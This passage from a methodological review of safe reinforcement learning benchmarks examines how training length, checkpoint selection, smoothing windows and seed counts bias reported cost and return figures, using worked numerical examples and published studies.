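Lu and colleagues compare the speed of these methods by the number of policy updates needed to reach an error ε. For the method of Müller and colleagues, this number grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. For the fastest of Lu and colleagues' own methods that update the policy once per multiplier update, it grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Their proofs cover small problems in which the policy is a table, and simple parametric policies,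 but not the neural networks in Safety Gym. A researcher running PPO-Lagrangian therefore has no theorem guaranteeing that the last policy is close to the limit after 10 million steps.

### Budgets in use

Published training budgets differ by a factor of several hundred. Some runs on Bullet-Safety-Gym last one or two million steps, while CRAX uses 500 million. Step counts alone understate the differences in training, because PPO-Lagrangian usually updates its multiplier once per epoch and the number of steps per epoch varies.

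| Experiments | Steps per run | Steps per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Point and Car | 10 million | 30,000 | 333 |
| Ray and colleagues, Doggo | 100 million | 60,000 | 1,667 |
| Stooke and colleagues, DoggoButton1 | 40 million | 13,312 | 3,005 |
| Wagner and colleagues | 20 million | 20,000 | 1,000 |

On the Doggo robot, Stooke and colleagues trained for fewer than half as many steps as Ray and colleagues but nearly twice as many epochs. If the cycle lasts a fixed number of epochs, two runs of 10 million steps with different batch sizes will end at different points in the cycle.

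Hardware explains much of the range. On the machine that Tomilin and colleagues used, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. At those speeds, simulating a single run of 500 million steps takes 7 to 46 hours. CRAX peaks at about 340,000 to 1 million steps per second, which cuts the time to 8 to 25 minutes.

The longer training budgets make it hard to combine results from different papers. In OmniSafe's runs of 10 million steps, P3O exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian and earned slightly less reward. In CRAX's much longer runs, P3O had the most cumulative violation on most of the easier tasks. The tasks and code also differ, so training length is only one possible cause of the discrepancy.

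### How length dilutes early harm

The cost rate and the average cost over training both depend on length even if the method behaves identically. Take Method A from the earlier comparison, with an average episode cost of 100 for the first 2 million steps and 20 from then on. After n million steps, its average cost over training is

$$\frac{2 \times 100 + (n-2) \times 20}{n} = 20 + \frac{160}{n}$$

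| Length of run | Average cost over training | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million steps | 36 | 360,000 |
| 32 million steps | 25 | 800,000 |
| 40 million steps | 24 | 960,000 |
| 500 million steps | 20.3 | 10.2 million |

With a limit of 25, method A fails after 10 million steps and passes after 40 million, even though the longer run includes all the harm of the shorter one plus another 600,000 units of cost. Method B has a steady cost of 30. Its average is lower than A's up to 16 million steps and higher after that, so which method has the better cost rate depends only on the length of training.

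CRAX's measure of cumulative violation has the same weakness, because it divides the sum of violations by the number of epochs. For Method A, it falls from 0.6 after 10 million steps to 0.15 after 40 million. The undivided sum that Stooke and colleagues used stays the same once violations stop.

Two simple remedies are to report total cost alongside the cost rate and to give both at fixed points, such as after 10 million steps, even if training continues. Researchers with shorter runs can then compare results over the same number of steps.

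### Choosing a budget

*Equal steps* for every method is the usual choice, and Ray and colleagues' dominance rule applies under this condition. It suits training on physical robots, where each step takes time and exposes people or equipment to danger. However, it doesn't account for differences in computing time. On Point Goal, Wagner and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian spent about 270 times as long on updates per epoch as their own method, SB-TRPO, which does without the additional networks that most of the other methods train to predict future reward and cost.

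*Equal computing* gives each method the same time on the same machine. For a team that trains only in simulation, this can be closer to the real constraint. But the result depends on the speed of the simulator. In Wagner and colleagues' measurements, update times per epoch were 0.26 for one method and 69.83 for another. If collecting the experience took 30 in the same units, the faster method would get 3.3 times as many steps as the slower one. With a simulator 100 times faster, it would get 125 times as many. Better code for one of the methods would also change the ratio.

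The choice between equal steps and equal computing matters most when comparing methods that use experience differently. *Off-policy* methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, while *on-policy* methods such as PPO discard each batch after using it. Ray and colleagues argue that methods without such a store are fundamentally limited in how far they can reduce harm during training, because they must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. In CRAX, the off-policy method SAC and its Lagrangian version matched their on-policy counterparts but ran at about a third of the speed. The two kinds would therefore tie if given equal steps, but equal computing would allow the on-policy methods about three times as many steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, avoid this problem by implementing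 all their methods as off-policy and plotting them against the same number of interactions.

If the step counts differ, the cost rate can be misleading. An off-policy run of 1 million steps with a cost rate of 0.05 has a total cost of 50,000. An on-policy run of 10 million steps with a lower cost rate of 0.03 has a total cost of 300,000, six times as much.

*Training to a plateau* means continuing until the results stop changing. This shows what each method can eventually achieve and avoids penalising slow learners for a short budget. However, the runs then differ in length, so their cost rates are no longer comparable. Some curves also keep swinging and never become flat, so this approach needs a sound test for a plateau.

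*A budget from the application* is based on how much training the user can carry out. A physical robot that takes ten actions per second needs 11.6 days of nonstop operation for 10 million steps and 579 days for 500 million. A laboratory that has the robot for two weeks has little use for results at 500 million steps, however accurate they are. Such a budget is specific to one user, but a general benchmark can serve several by reporting at a few fixed lengths, for instance 1, 10 and 100 million steps.

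For a general comparison in simulation, training every method for the same number of steps and stating the computing time is the easiest rule to check and repeat. The budget should be long enough for the slowest method to reach a plateau. If that method does not plateau, the paper should report this.

### Testing for a plateau

Waiting for the curve to flatten does not work, because a sine wave is flattest at its peaks and troughs. In the earlier example, the cost stays between 37 and 40 for 20 epochs around each peak. A rule that stops training after 20 steady epochs would tend to stop near a peak or trough and report one of the two least representative values.

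A better test compares the average cost in two long windows at the end of training. Each window must cover at least one full cycle, because half-cycle windows in the example can have averages of 34.5 and 15.5 without any lasting change. For each seed i, D_i is the average cost in the later window minus the average in the earlier one. The test is passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean of D_i over seeds lies within a margin chosen beforehand, such as ±2.5.

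Suppose five seeds give differences of −1.2, 0.8, −0.5, 1.6 and −0.2. The mean is 0.1 and the interval runs from about −0.95 to 1.15, so the cost has levelled off to within the margin. Finding no statistically significant trend is not enough to show this. With few seeds, the interval may be wide enough to include zero even when the trend is large, so the noisiest experiments would pass most easily.

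The return needs the same test, because an agent can hold its cost steady at the limit while still learning the task. The reported figures should come from new evaluation episodes, because the windows that passed the test were selected for agreeing and may have agreed by chance.

Wagner and colleagues' results show why one flat curve is not enough to fix the length of training. They trained for 20 million steps and report that longer training can keep improving both reward and safety for SB-TRPO, while the other methods level off. Their evidence from longer training covers one task, Point Button, where SB-TRPO was still improving in a run 125% longer. This suggests that 20 million steps was too short to show what SB-TRPO can do on that task. But the effect of more training varied by task. On Hopper Velocity, SB-TRPO quickly reached a high reward, which then slowly declined as the cost improved.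 On Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. More training can therefore improve one measure and worsen another, and a researcher who extends training needs to extend it for every method and every task.

### Stopping after looking at the curve

Researchers watch their curves during training and may be tempted to stop when their own method looks good. Doing so biases the comparison even if the curves don't swing. Suppose a new method has a true average cost of 30, its rival has 25, and both curves are flat. Each epoch's estimate comes from 30 episodes and has a standard error of 5.5, as before. At any one epoch, the new method has about a 26% chance of looking safer. If the researcher checks at ten epochs and stops at the first favourable one, the worse method has a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

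Choosing when to stop training biases results more when the cost swings. If the cost is 25 plus or minus 15, a researcher who waits for the low point can report 10 for their own method, while a rival method stopped at an arbitrary moment averages 25, even if the two methods are identical.

Extending a run after a bad reading is the same practice as stopping early after a good one. If the cost is 31 at the planned end, the researcher adds a million steps, and if it is then 24, the run ends there. Because runs are extended only after bad readings, a run with a cost of 24 at the planned end would not have been given the extra million steps, which might have brought the cost back to 31.

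Stopping training when the results look good resembles picking the best saved checkpoint, but it is harder for a reader to detect. A paper that picks a checkpoint can still show the full training curve. If training stops early, the curve ends there too, and the paper has no record of any bad readings that would have followed. An odd budget, such as 8.7 million steps, or an unexplained difference in length for one method is a reason for suspicion.

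Fixing the length of training before the first run avoids the bias that comes from choosing it based on the results. A stopping rule that depends on the data is acceptable if the researcher writes it down in advance, applies it to every method and measures the result on new episodes. If a run turns out to be too short, the honest course is to extend training by the same amount for all methods and publish the results at both lengths.

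## Choosing which checkpoint to report

A training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, but a results table usually shows one figure per method. Take the hypothetical PPO-Lagrangian run from the first section, with invented returns added to its costs:

| Steps (millions) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode cost | 12 | 38 | 18 | 31 | 24 |
| Return | 8 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 19 |

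The final policy has a cost of 24. The checkpoint with the lowest cost, 12, comes from 3 million steps and has barely learned the task. The one with the highest return, at 9 million steps, has a cost of 31, which exceeds the limit of 25. Among the checkpoints within the limit, the one at 7 million steps has the highest return, with a cost of 18. A paper could therefore report any of these four costs for the same run.

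### Three rules in use

Reporting the *final policy* requires no choice once the training length is fixed. It is also the natural rule in offline safe reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Measuring the cost of each checkpoint would mean running it, which the offline setting is meant to avoid. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the final checkpoint on all 38 of their datasets. Each figure averages 180 test episodes, 20 for each combination of three seeds and three cost limits. Picking a checkpoint by its predicted cost would be risky, because they found many offline methods estimate the cost of their own policies poorly.

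However, Liu and colleagues' rule prevents selection only among checkpoints, not among settings. They tuned each method's settings by running policies in the simulator and kept the settings that performed best. They acknowledge this and say that tuning without access to the simulator is an open problem.

The *best checkpoint* is the one with the best measured score, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is the return. Tianshou, a general-purpose library, lets users supply a function that saves the policy whenever its test score improves. There are also selection methods for language models, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). In a safety benchmark, choosing by return alone can favour a policy that breaks the constraint, as at 9 million steps above, while choosing by cost alone can favour one that does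 nothing useful.

The *best safe checkpoint* is the one with the highest return among those whose measured cost is within the limit. FSRL, a library for safe reinforcement learning built on Tianshou, uses this rule for the checkpoint it labels "best". If no checkpoint's measured cost is within the limit, FSRL keeps the one with the highest return, however high its cost. If the user provides no separate test environments, FSRL uses the costs from the training episodes. Those costs come from slightly earlier versions of the policy, because FSRL updates the policy after collecting the episodes.

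FSRL also stores the measurements that led it to select the "best" model, as `best_reward` and `best_cost`, and these figures are biased by the selection. The evaluation script described in FSRL's *Get Started* runs new episodes instead, 20 in the example command. It loads the ordinary saved model by default and the "best" one with the option `--best 1`. Because this option can change the reporting rule, a paper that uses the script should state which model was loaded.

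### Why the lowest reading is too low

Any measured cost is only an estimate from a finite number of episodes, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Suppose a run has K checkpoints with the same true cost μ, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the lowest reading is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k X_k\big] = \mu - \sigma\, m_K, \qquad m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

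Here X_k is the reading for checkpoint k, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The chance that K independent standard normal values all lie below z is Φ(z)^K. Its derivative, Kφ(z)Φ(z)^(K−1), is the density of the highest value, and m_K is the mean of that density. By symmetry, the lowest value is −m_K on average. For example, m_5 ≈ 1.16, m_10 ≈ 1.54, m_20 ≈ 1.87 and m_100 ≈ 2.51.

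Suppose two methods both have a true cost of 30, over the limit of 25, and the researcher reports the lowest of ten readings for each. If the readings have a standard deviation of 5, the expected reported cost is 30 − 1.54 × 5 = 22.3. If the standard deviation is 2, it is 26.9. Only the noisier method appears to pass, although the two are equally unsafe. The chance that at least one of the ten readings falls within the limit is 82% for the noisier method and 6% for the steadier one.

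Selecting the lowest reading can also make the worse method look better. If the steadier method had a true cost of 26, its lowest reading would average 22.9, still above the noisier method's 22.3.

The noise in a reading, σ, depends on how much the policy's cost varies between episodes. With 36 test episodes per reading, a standard deviation of 30 between episodes gives σ = 5, and a standard deviation of 12 gives σ = 2. The rule therefore favours the policy whose cost varies more, which is also more likely to have episodes with very high cost.

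More test episodes reduce the bias, but more checkpoints increase it. This table shows how far the lowest reading falls below the true cost on average, if the cost has a standard deviation of 30 between episodes:

| Checkpoints compared | 20 episodes each | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

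Costs cannot be negative and are often skewed, so the normal approximation is rough for the small tests in the first column. But tests of that size are common. Liu and colleagues use 20 episodes per seed at each limit, and so does *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With enough seeds, such tests can be adequate for a policy fixed in advance, but they are a poor basis for picking the lowest of many readings.

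In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem when researchers choose among trained agents. They trained agents from ten seeds on each of five Atari games and ran each agent for 100 games. Even a single trained agent's scores could vary widely. On the game Q\*bert, the scores from one algorithm fell into two clusters, and the mean was among the least common values. They warn that picking the top score tends to favour the most variable agent, and that this bias grows with more candidates and fewer test episodes.

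The best-safe-checkpoint rule has a similar bias, even though it doesn't select for the lowest cost. Among cost readings with a true mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, those below the limit of 25 average 22.4, so a checkpoint selected from this run looks comfortably safe. The problem gets worse if higher returns come with higher costs. Suppose a run has five checkpoints with a true cost of 20 and a return of 20, and five with a true cost of 30 and a return of 25. If cost readings have a standard deviation of 5 and return is measured accurately, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five unsafe checkpoints measures as safe. If that happens, the rule selects an unsafe policy, even though the run produced safe ones.

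### Has selection found a safer policy?

So far, the checkpoints compared by cost alone were equally safe, so selection could only make the chosen one look safer than it was. In practice, checkpoints differ in safety, partly because of the swings described in the previous section, and selection can find a policy safer than the others.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true costs across checkpoints and s the standard deviation of the test noise. If both are normal and independent, the readings have variance σ² = τ² + s². The lowest reading still averages μ − σm_K, but the true cost of the selected policy averages

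$$\mu - m_K\,\sigma\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the apparent improvement that is real. With an average cost of 30 across ten checkpoints and σ = 5, three very different cases give the same winning reading:

| Differences between checkpoints (τ) | Test noise (s) | Winning reading | True cost of the selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
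| 5 | 0 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

To distinguish these cases, the researcher runs the selected checkpoint on new episodes and reports only those results. Because the new episodes were not used to choose the checkpoint, their average cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected cost.

The old readings still help measure what selection achieved. The average of all ten is an unbiased estimate of the average checkpoint's cost. In the middle row, that average would be about 30, compared with about 25.1 on the fresh test and 22.3 for the winning reading. Selection therefore lowered the true cost by about 4.9, and luck lowered the winning reading by another 2.8. These are expected values, so the researcher should average the differences over seeds before drawing conclusions.

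The fresh test works only if its result doesn't change the choice of checkpoint. If the selected checkpoint fails and the researcher tries the next best ones in turn until one passes, the researcher has used the fresh episodes for selection too, and the final choice needs another new set of episodes.

Clary and colleagues recommend retesting as one of several corrections. Another is cross-validation, in which researchers split each checkpoint's test episodes into two halves, choose a checkpoint using one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This needs no extra episodes. But the two halves may lead to different checkpoints, so the average measures how well the selection rule works, not how safe any one policy is.

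### A selected checkpoint and a fixed endpoint

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used separate episodes to select checkpoints and to test them. They compared eight methods on two tasks, keeping a wheeled vehicle in its lane and flying a small drone through a vertical loop under a ceiling. All eight methods followed the same procedure, with ten seeds each. For each seed, they selected one checkpoint using periodic evaluations of ten episodes, then ran it for 1,000 episodes. This gave 10,000 test episodes per method.

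The long test matters because an episode counted as safe only if it had no violations, and ten episodes are too few to detect rare failures. On the lane-keeping task, model predictive shielding was safe in 97.8% of test episodes. A policy with that rate has an 80% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation, so it would usually have looked perfect in the selection stage. Over 1,000 episodes, it would fail about 22 times.

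Yun and colleagues describe the procedure but not the criterion for choosing a checkpoint, which makes the weaker results ambiguous. SAC-Lagrangian was safe in only 30% of lane-keeping episodes, and its worst seed was never safe. Either that run had no safe checkpoint, or the procedure selected a policy that followed the intended path more closely instead of a safe one.

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained every method for 200,000 steps with five seeds and reported the final policy rather than selecting a checkpoint. They chose settings on separate training seeds and then froze them. However, they disclose that they used the same test scenarios during development, so their settings may suit those scenarios unusually well.

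One result from Mguni and colleagues shows how a fixed endpoint can affect a comparison. They ran their method, MINT, five times on HalfCheetah, a running task that had no safety constraint in this experiment. Four runs had returns of 2,146 to 2,196, but the fifth collapsed and ended at −399. They included it in the average, which was 1,650, slightly below a simpler method's 1,676. MINT would have had the higher average if a best-checkpoint rule had replaced the collapsed policy with an earlier one that scored above about −270, provided the other method's figure stayed the same.

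These protocols suit different users. Someone who can test several policies before installing one wants to know how good the selected policy will be. Someone who will use whatever policy exists when training ends needs the results at the fixed endpoint, including those from collapsed runs. A researcher describing how the method usually behaves late in training can average over several checkpoints.

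### When selection is fair

The main argument for selection is that nobody would knowingly install a bad checkpoint when a better one is available. Late training can be very unstable. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023, *For SALE*) measured this instability for TD3, a widely used off-policy algorithm, over the last million steps of 5-million-step runs. After any given evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. Reporting only final policies would penalise a method for an unlucky last update that a careful user could have avoided.

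A result from a selected checkpoint reflects both the method and the selection rule, so the paper should state which checkpoints were candidates, how many episodes each reading used, what the selection criterion was and what happens if no checkpoint passes. Every method in the comparison needs the same rule and the same number of candidates. Even with equal noise, a method with 20 candidates has an unfair advantage over one with ten. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and every checkpoint has a true cost of 30, the lowest reading averages 20.7 with 20 candidates and 22.3 with ten.

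The episodes used to select a checkpoint also count towards the total steps and cost of producing the policy. Testing 333 checkpoints for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes about 6.7 million steps, equal to two thirds of the 10 million used for training. If the average episode cost is 30, selection on a physical robot adds about 200,000 units of cost.

TD7, which Fujimoto and colleagues built on TD3, avoids the extra episodes by selecting checkpoints during training. Most off-policy algorithms update the policy after every step, so no single policy completes an episode. TD7 instead keeps the policy fixed for several *assessment episodes*, which it uses to judge the policy, and adds their data to the stored experience it trains on. It then performs the postponed updates.

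TD7 scores each policy by its lowest return across the assessment episodes, which penalises policies that occasionally do very badly. It assesses each policy for up to 20 episodes and saves the policy if its score beats the saved policy's. As soon as one episode's return falls below the saved policy's score, the assessment ends and training resumes. For the first 750,000 steps, TD7 uses one assessment episode per policy, because long assessments slow early learning. It then multiplies the saved policy's score by 0.9 once, because a score from a single episode may be too high. Final results come from separate test episodes.

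To isolate the effect of selection, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained TD7 in exactly the same way but tested the current policy instead of the saved one. These are the mean returns after 1 million steps, with ten seeds and 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Saved checkpoint | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,434 ± 155 | 17,420 ± 273 |
| Hopper | 3,512 ± 315 | 2,940 ± 636 |
| Walker2d | 6,097 ± 570 | 5,765 ± 800 |
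| Ant | 8,509 ± 422 | 8,748 ± 397 |
| Humanoid | 7,429 ± 153 | 7,162 ± 274 |

The saved checkpoint had the higher mean on four of the five tasks, but the intervals overlapped on all of them. The largest gain, 19% on Hopper, was also one of the least certain. Selecting a checkpoint therefore helped modestly on average here.

TD7 selects checkpoints by their lowest episode return and ignores cost. A safety version could use the highest episode cost instead, and end an assessment once an episode costs more than the saved policy's worst episode. Unlike selecting by the mean, this would penalize erratic policies. The published figure would still need to come from separate test episodes. TD7 never reassesses a saved policy, so a lucky set of 20 episodes can keep a mediocre one in place for a long time.

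## Averaging and smoothing the cost curve

A single cost reading depends on which episodes fell into the last batch and on where the run was in its cycle, so researchers usually average several readings. Some do this only to make a plotted curve easier to follow. Others report the average as the result, so it can determine whether a method passes.

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to push a box past obstacles. They smoothed the training curves "for better visualization", but the results in their table come from a separate test of each final policy over 50 episodes. In many other papers, the number in the table is an average over the last part of training.

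### Windows in use

The *window* is the stretch of training that an average covers. The logging software often sets it by default. OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, can use a different window for each logged quantity. MASA, another such library, has a default window of 100, according to its *Logging* documentation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses OmniSafe and defines training cost as the mean over the last 100 completed episodes.

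Other papers choose their own windows. For the plain PPO scores that serve as their reference values, Ray and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last five epochs to reduce noise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* compares its method, SAC-ALaM, with others over the final 10% of 4 million steps. Wagner and colleagues use one window for their table and another for their plots. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the windows compare as follows:

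| Figure | Window | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Table in Wagner and colleagues | Last 50 episodes | 50 |
| Training cost in Tetteh and Fleming | Last 100 episodes | 100 |
| Reference values in Ray and colleagues, Point and Car | Last 5 epochs | 150 |
| SAC-ALaM comparison | Last 10% of training | 400 |
| Plots in Wagner and colleagues | Past 20 epochs | 400 |

A reported cost can also be an average of averages. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, an epoch has 20 episodes and the "final-epoch" cost averages 100 episodes, or five epochs. For some results, they then average the last ten logged values. This average covers 14 epochs and gives the last one a weight of 2%, compared with 10% in a plain average of ten epochs.

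The choice of window changed which of their runs passed. They trained the same method twice with the same five seeds and settings on FormulaOne, a task in which a car drives along a walled track. These are the training costs, with a limit of 25:

| Seed | Set A, final epoch | Set A, last ten | Set B, final epoch | Set B, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 36.4 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
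| 456 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 13.3 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Within the limit | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Set A has more passing runs at the final epoch, and set B has more over the last ten, although the method is identical. In set A, the count stays at four, but the failing run changes from seed 123 to seed 456. Set B has the lower mean cost either way. (In the same study, two other methods swap places on return between windows of five and ten epochs.)

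### What an average hides

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost alternates between 5 and 45 from one epoch to the next. The average cost is 25, which meets the limit, but half of the epochs exceed it by 20, so the mean excess is 10 per epoch.

Averaging can only hide excess, never add it. For any K readings J_1 to J_K and any limit d,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k - d\Big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ J_k - d)$$

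The left side is the amount by which the average reading exceeds the limit, and the right side is the average of the individual readings' excesses. Each term on the right is at least J_k − d and at least zero, so their average is at least as large as the left side. The gap between the two sides equals the mean excess above the limit or the mean shortfall below it, whichever is smaller. In the example both are 10, so the average hides the whole violation. The gap is zero if all readings lie on the same side of the limit.

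The order of operations therefore matters. Ray and colleagues compute the excess of each run first and then average over seeds and environments, so a very safe run cannot offset an unsafe one. Someone who computes cumulative violation from a smoothed curve does the reverse and gets too low a figure. For a cost that follows a sine wave with a cycle of T epochs, a window of n epochs multiplies the swing by

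$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi n/T)}{\pi n/T}\right|$$

With the earlier example of 25 plus or minus 15 and a cycle of 99 epochs, this gives:

| Window | Remaining swing | Mean excess of the smoothed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | ±15.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 epochs | ±14.9 | 4.8 |
| 20 epochs | ±14.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 epochs | ±9.5 | 3.0 |
| 99 epochs | 0 | 0 |

A little smoothing before computing the excess can still help, because it reduces the false excess from noise. In the earlier example of a steady policy exactly at the limit, averaging five epochs first cuts the false excess from 2.2 to about 1.0. As the table shows, this averaging leaves a slow swing almost intact.

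### Lag

Most smoothing looks backwards, so the smoothed curve trails the real one. The *exponential moving average* is a common type, which Ray's *MetricsLogger API* offers alongside fixed windows (Ray is a software library, unrelated to Ray and colleagues). It blends each new reading J_t into the previous average S_{t−1}:

$$S_t = w\,S_{t-1} + (1-w)\,J_t$$

A reading that is i epochs old has weight (1−w)wⁱ, and the average age of the readings is w/(1−w). With w = 0.9, the average age is nine epochs, so if the cost follows a steady trend, the smoothed curve shows the value from nine epochs ago.

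Suppose one method's cost is rising by 1 per epoch and has reached 30, while another's is falling by 1 per epoch and has reached 20. Their smoothed costs are 21 and 29. With a limit of 25, the first method appears to meet the constraint and the second appears to violate it, though the reverse is now true.

A plain average of the last n readings trails a trend by (n−1)/2 readings, or 9.5 epochs in Wagner and colleagues' plots. Switching to an exponential average doesn't reduce the lag if it removes the same amount of noise. For example, an exponential average with w = 0.9 removes as much independent noise as a plain average of 19 readings and has the same lag.

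Lag also matters when the cost swings. In the 99-epoch cycle, a 20-epoch average is still at 17 when the rising cost passes 25. A centred window, which uses readings from both sides of each point, avoids this lag in the middle of a curve. Most papers take their result at the end of training, where there are no later readings to use.

### When a window average is the right estimate

A window average is the expected cost of a mixture of the policies in the window. Nobody intends to deploy that mixture, or the mixture policies in convergence theorems. If costs alternate between 5 and 45, the average is about 25, but none of the policies has a cost near 25.

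The window average is still the right estimate for some purposes. If the cost fluctuates around a settled level, the final policy is in effect an arbitrary draw from that fluctuation, and the window average estimates the mean cost of such draws. That mean is what matters to someone who will train the method again and stop at an arbitrary point in the cycle. The average is also less noisy than the last reading because it covers more episodes. None of this holds if the cost is still rising or falling, so the window average needs the plateau test described earlier.

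Someone deploying a single policy needs to know that policy's cost, which an average over training episodes may not match. In Tetteh and Fleming's FormulaOne experiments, one set of PPO-Lagrangian runs had a mean cost of 55.8 over the last 100 training episodes, but the final policies averaged 108.6 in separate tests. In another set with different settings, the mean cost was 20.9 in training and 10.7 in the tests. The tests also ran without random exploration, and the sets had only three and two runs respectively, so averaging over 100 episodes is only one possible cause of the gaps.

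### Why readings from one run are not independent

A run of 333 epochs produces 333 cost readings, but the last 100 are not 100 independent samples. PPO's updates are small and the multiplier corrects slowly, so if one reading is above average, the next probably is too.

Suppose neighbouring readings have a correlation of ρ, readings two epochs apart have ρ², and so on. For large n, the mean of n readings is then about as precise as the mean of

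$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent readings. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.9, that is about five. The usual standard error, which divides by the square root of 100, would be too small by a factor of more than four.

Averages over overlapping windows are correlated even if the episodes are independent. When a program logs the mean of the last 100 episodes after every 20 new ones, neighbouring values share 80 episodes and have a correlation of 0.8. The mean of ten consecutive values is about as precise as the mean of 2.4 independent ones.

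More readings from one run cannot show how another run would have turned out. Tetteh and Fleming therefore enter one number per run into their statistical tests, the mean over its last ten logged epochs. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variation between runs and within a run separately. For variation between runs, they filter out the fast fluctuations within each run, then take the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) across runs. For variation within a run, they take the change from each reading to the next and compute the interquartile range of those changes in a sliding window.

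### Choosing a window

As in the plateau test, the window should cover at least one full oscillation. For a sine wave, averaging over more than one cycle leaves less than 22% of the swing, and averaging over a whole number of cycles leaves none. In the 99-epoch example, a window of 100 episodes covers only 3% of a cycle. It reduces the noise between episodes, but the result still depends on where in the cycle training stopped. If the last full cycle still includes early learning, the run is too short for this average, and a smaller window would not solve the problem.

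Researchers can estimate the length of the cycle from pilot runs whose results they don't report. Methods may oscillate at different speeds, so the window for all of them should be based on the slowest. Stating the window in environment steps keeps it equal when methods use different batch sizes. The window should also cover the same stage of training in every run. Some of Tetteh and Fleming's runs stopped early, and for those they used the last epochs available. The "last ten" epochs are 16 to 25 for a run that ended at epoch 25, but 41 to 50 for a complete run.

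The researcher needs to fix the window before seeing the results. Suppose two methods are equally safe and their readings have independent noise of equal size. A researcher who checks both the final epoch and the mean of the last ten, then reports whichever favours the new method, has a 70% chance of making it look safer. With one window fixed in advance, the chance is 50%. Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable settings in their measures small for this reason. They ask researchers to state the remaining settings, including window size and filter settings, and to hold them constant across experiments.

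A paper should show the raw curve of every seed alongside the average, because averaging can hide swings that occur at different times in different seeds. Tetteh and Fleming plot each seed as a faint line behind the mean, with a dashed line at the limit. The share of epochs over the limit and the mean excess, both computed before any heavy smoothing, measure violations that the average can hide.

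Chan and colleagues also use the *drawdown*, which is how far performance has fallen from its best level so far. The equivalent for cost is the rise above the lowest cost so far. It reaches 40 in the run that alternates between 5 and 45, and stays at zero in a run with a constant cost of 25.

Even a raw curve can mislead if the readings are too far apart. Chan and colleagues caution that most of their measures are unaffected by how often the researcher evaluates the agent, but only if performance has no cyclical pattern. If the researcher records only every second epoch of the alternating run, the curve is flat at either 5 or 45, depending on which epoch is recorded first.

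## Deciding how many training seeds to run

Researchers repeat the training with different seeds because more readings from one run cannot show how another would have ended. The experiments described so far range from three seeds per method in Safety Gym to ten in CRAX, with five in OmniSafe's case study. Tetteh and Fleming use more seeds for harder tasks. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, they use three for the easy setting, five for the medium one and ten for the hard one.

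Small numbers of training runs are common throughout reinforcement learning. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at 18 papers with MuJoCo tasks from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

### Identical methods that looked different

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that an average over five runs can be misleading. They trained TRPO, a widely used algorithm, ten times on the running task HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average curve. The two curves were far apart, and a t-test comparing the groups' means gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

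The t-value of −9.09 and the p-value of 0.0016 are averages over the whole training curve. A single test of five runs against five with that t-value would have a p-value below 0.0001, so 0.0016 is not the probability of such a split. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the most extreme division always produces a large gap. The experiment shows that identical methods can look different, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

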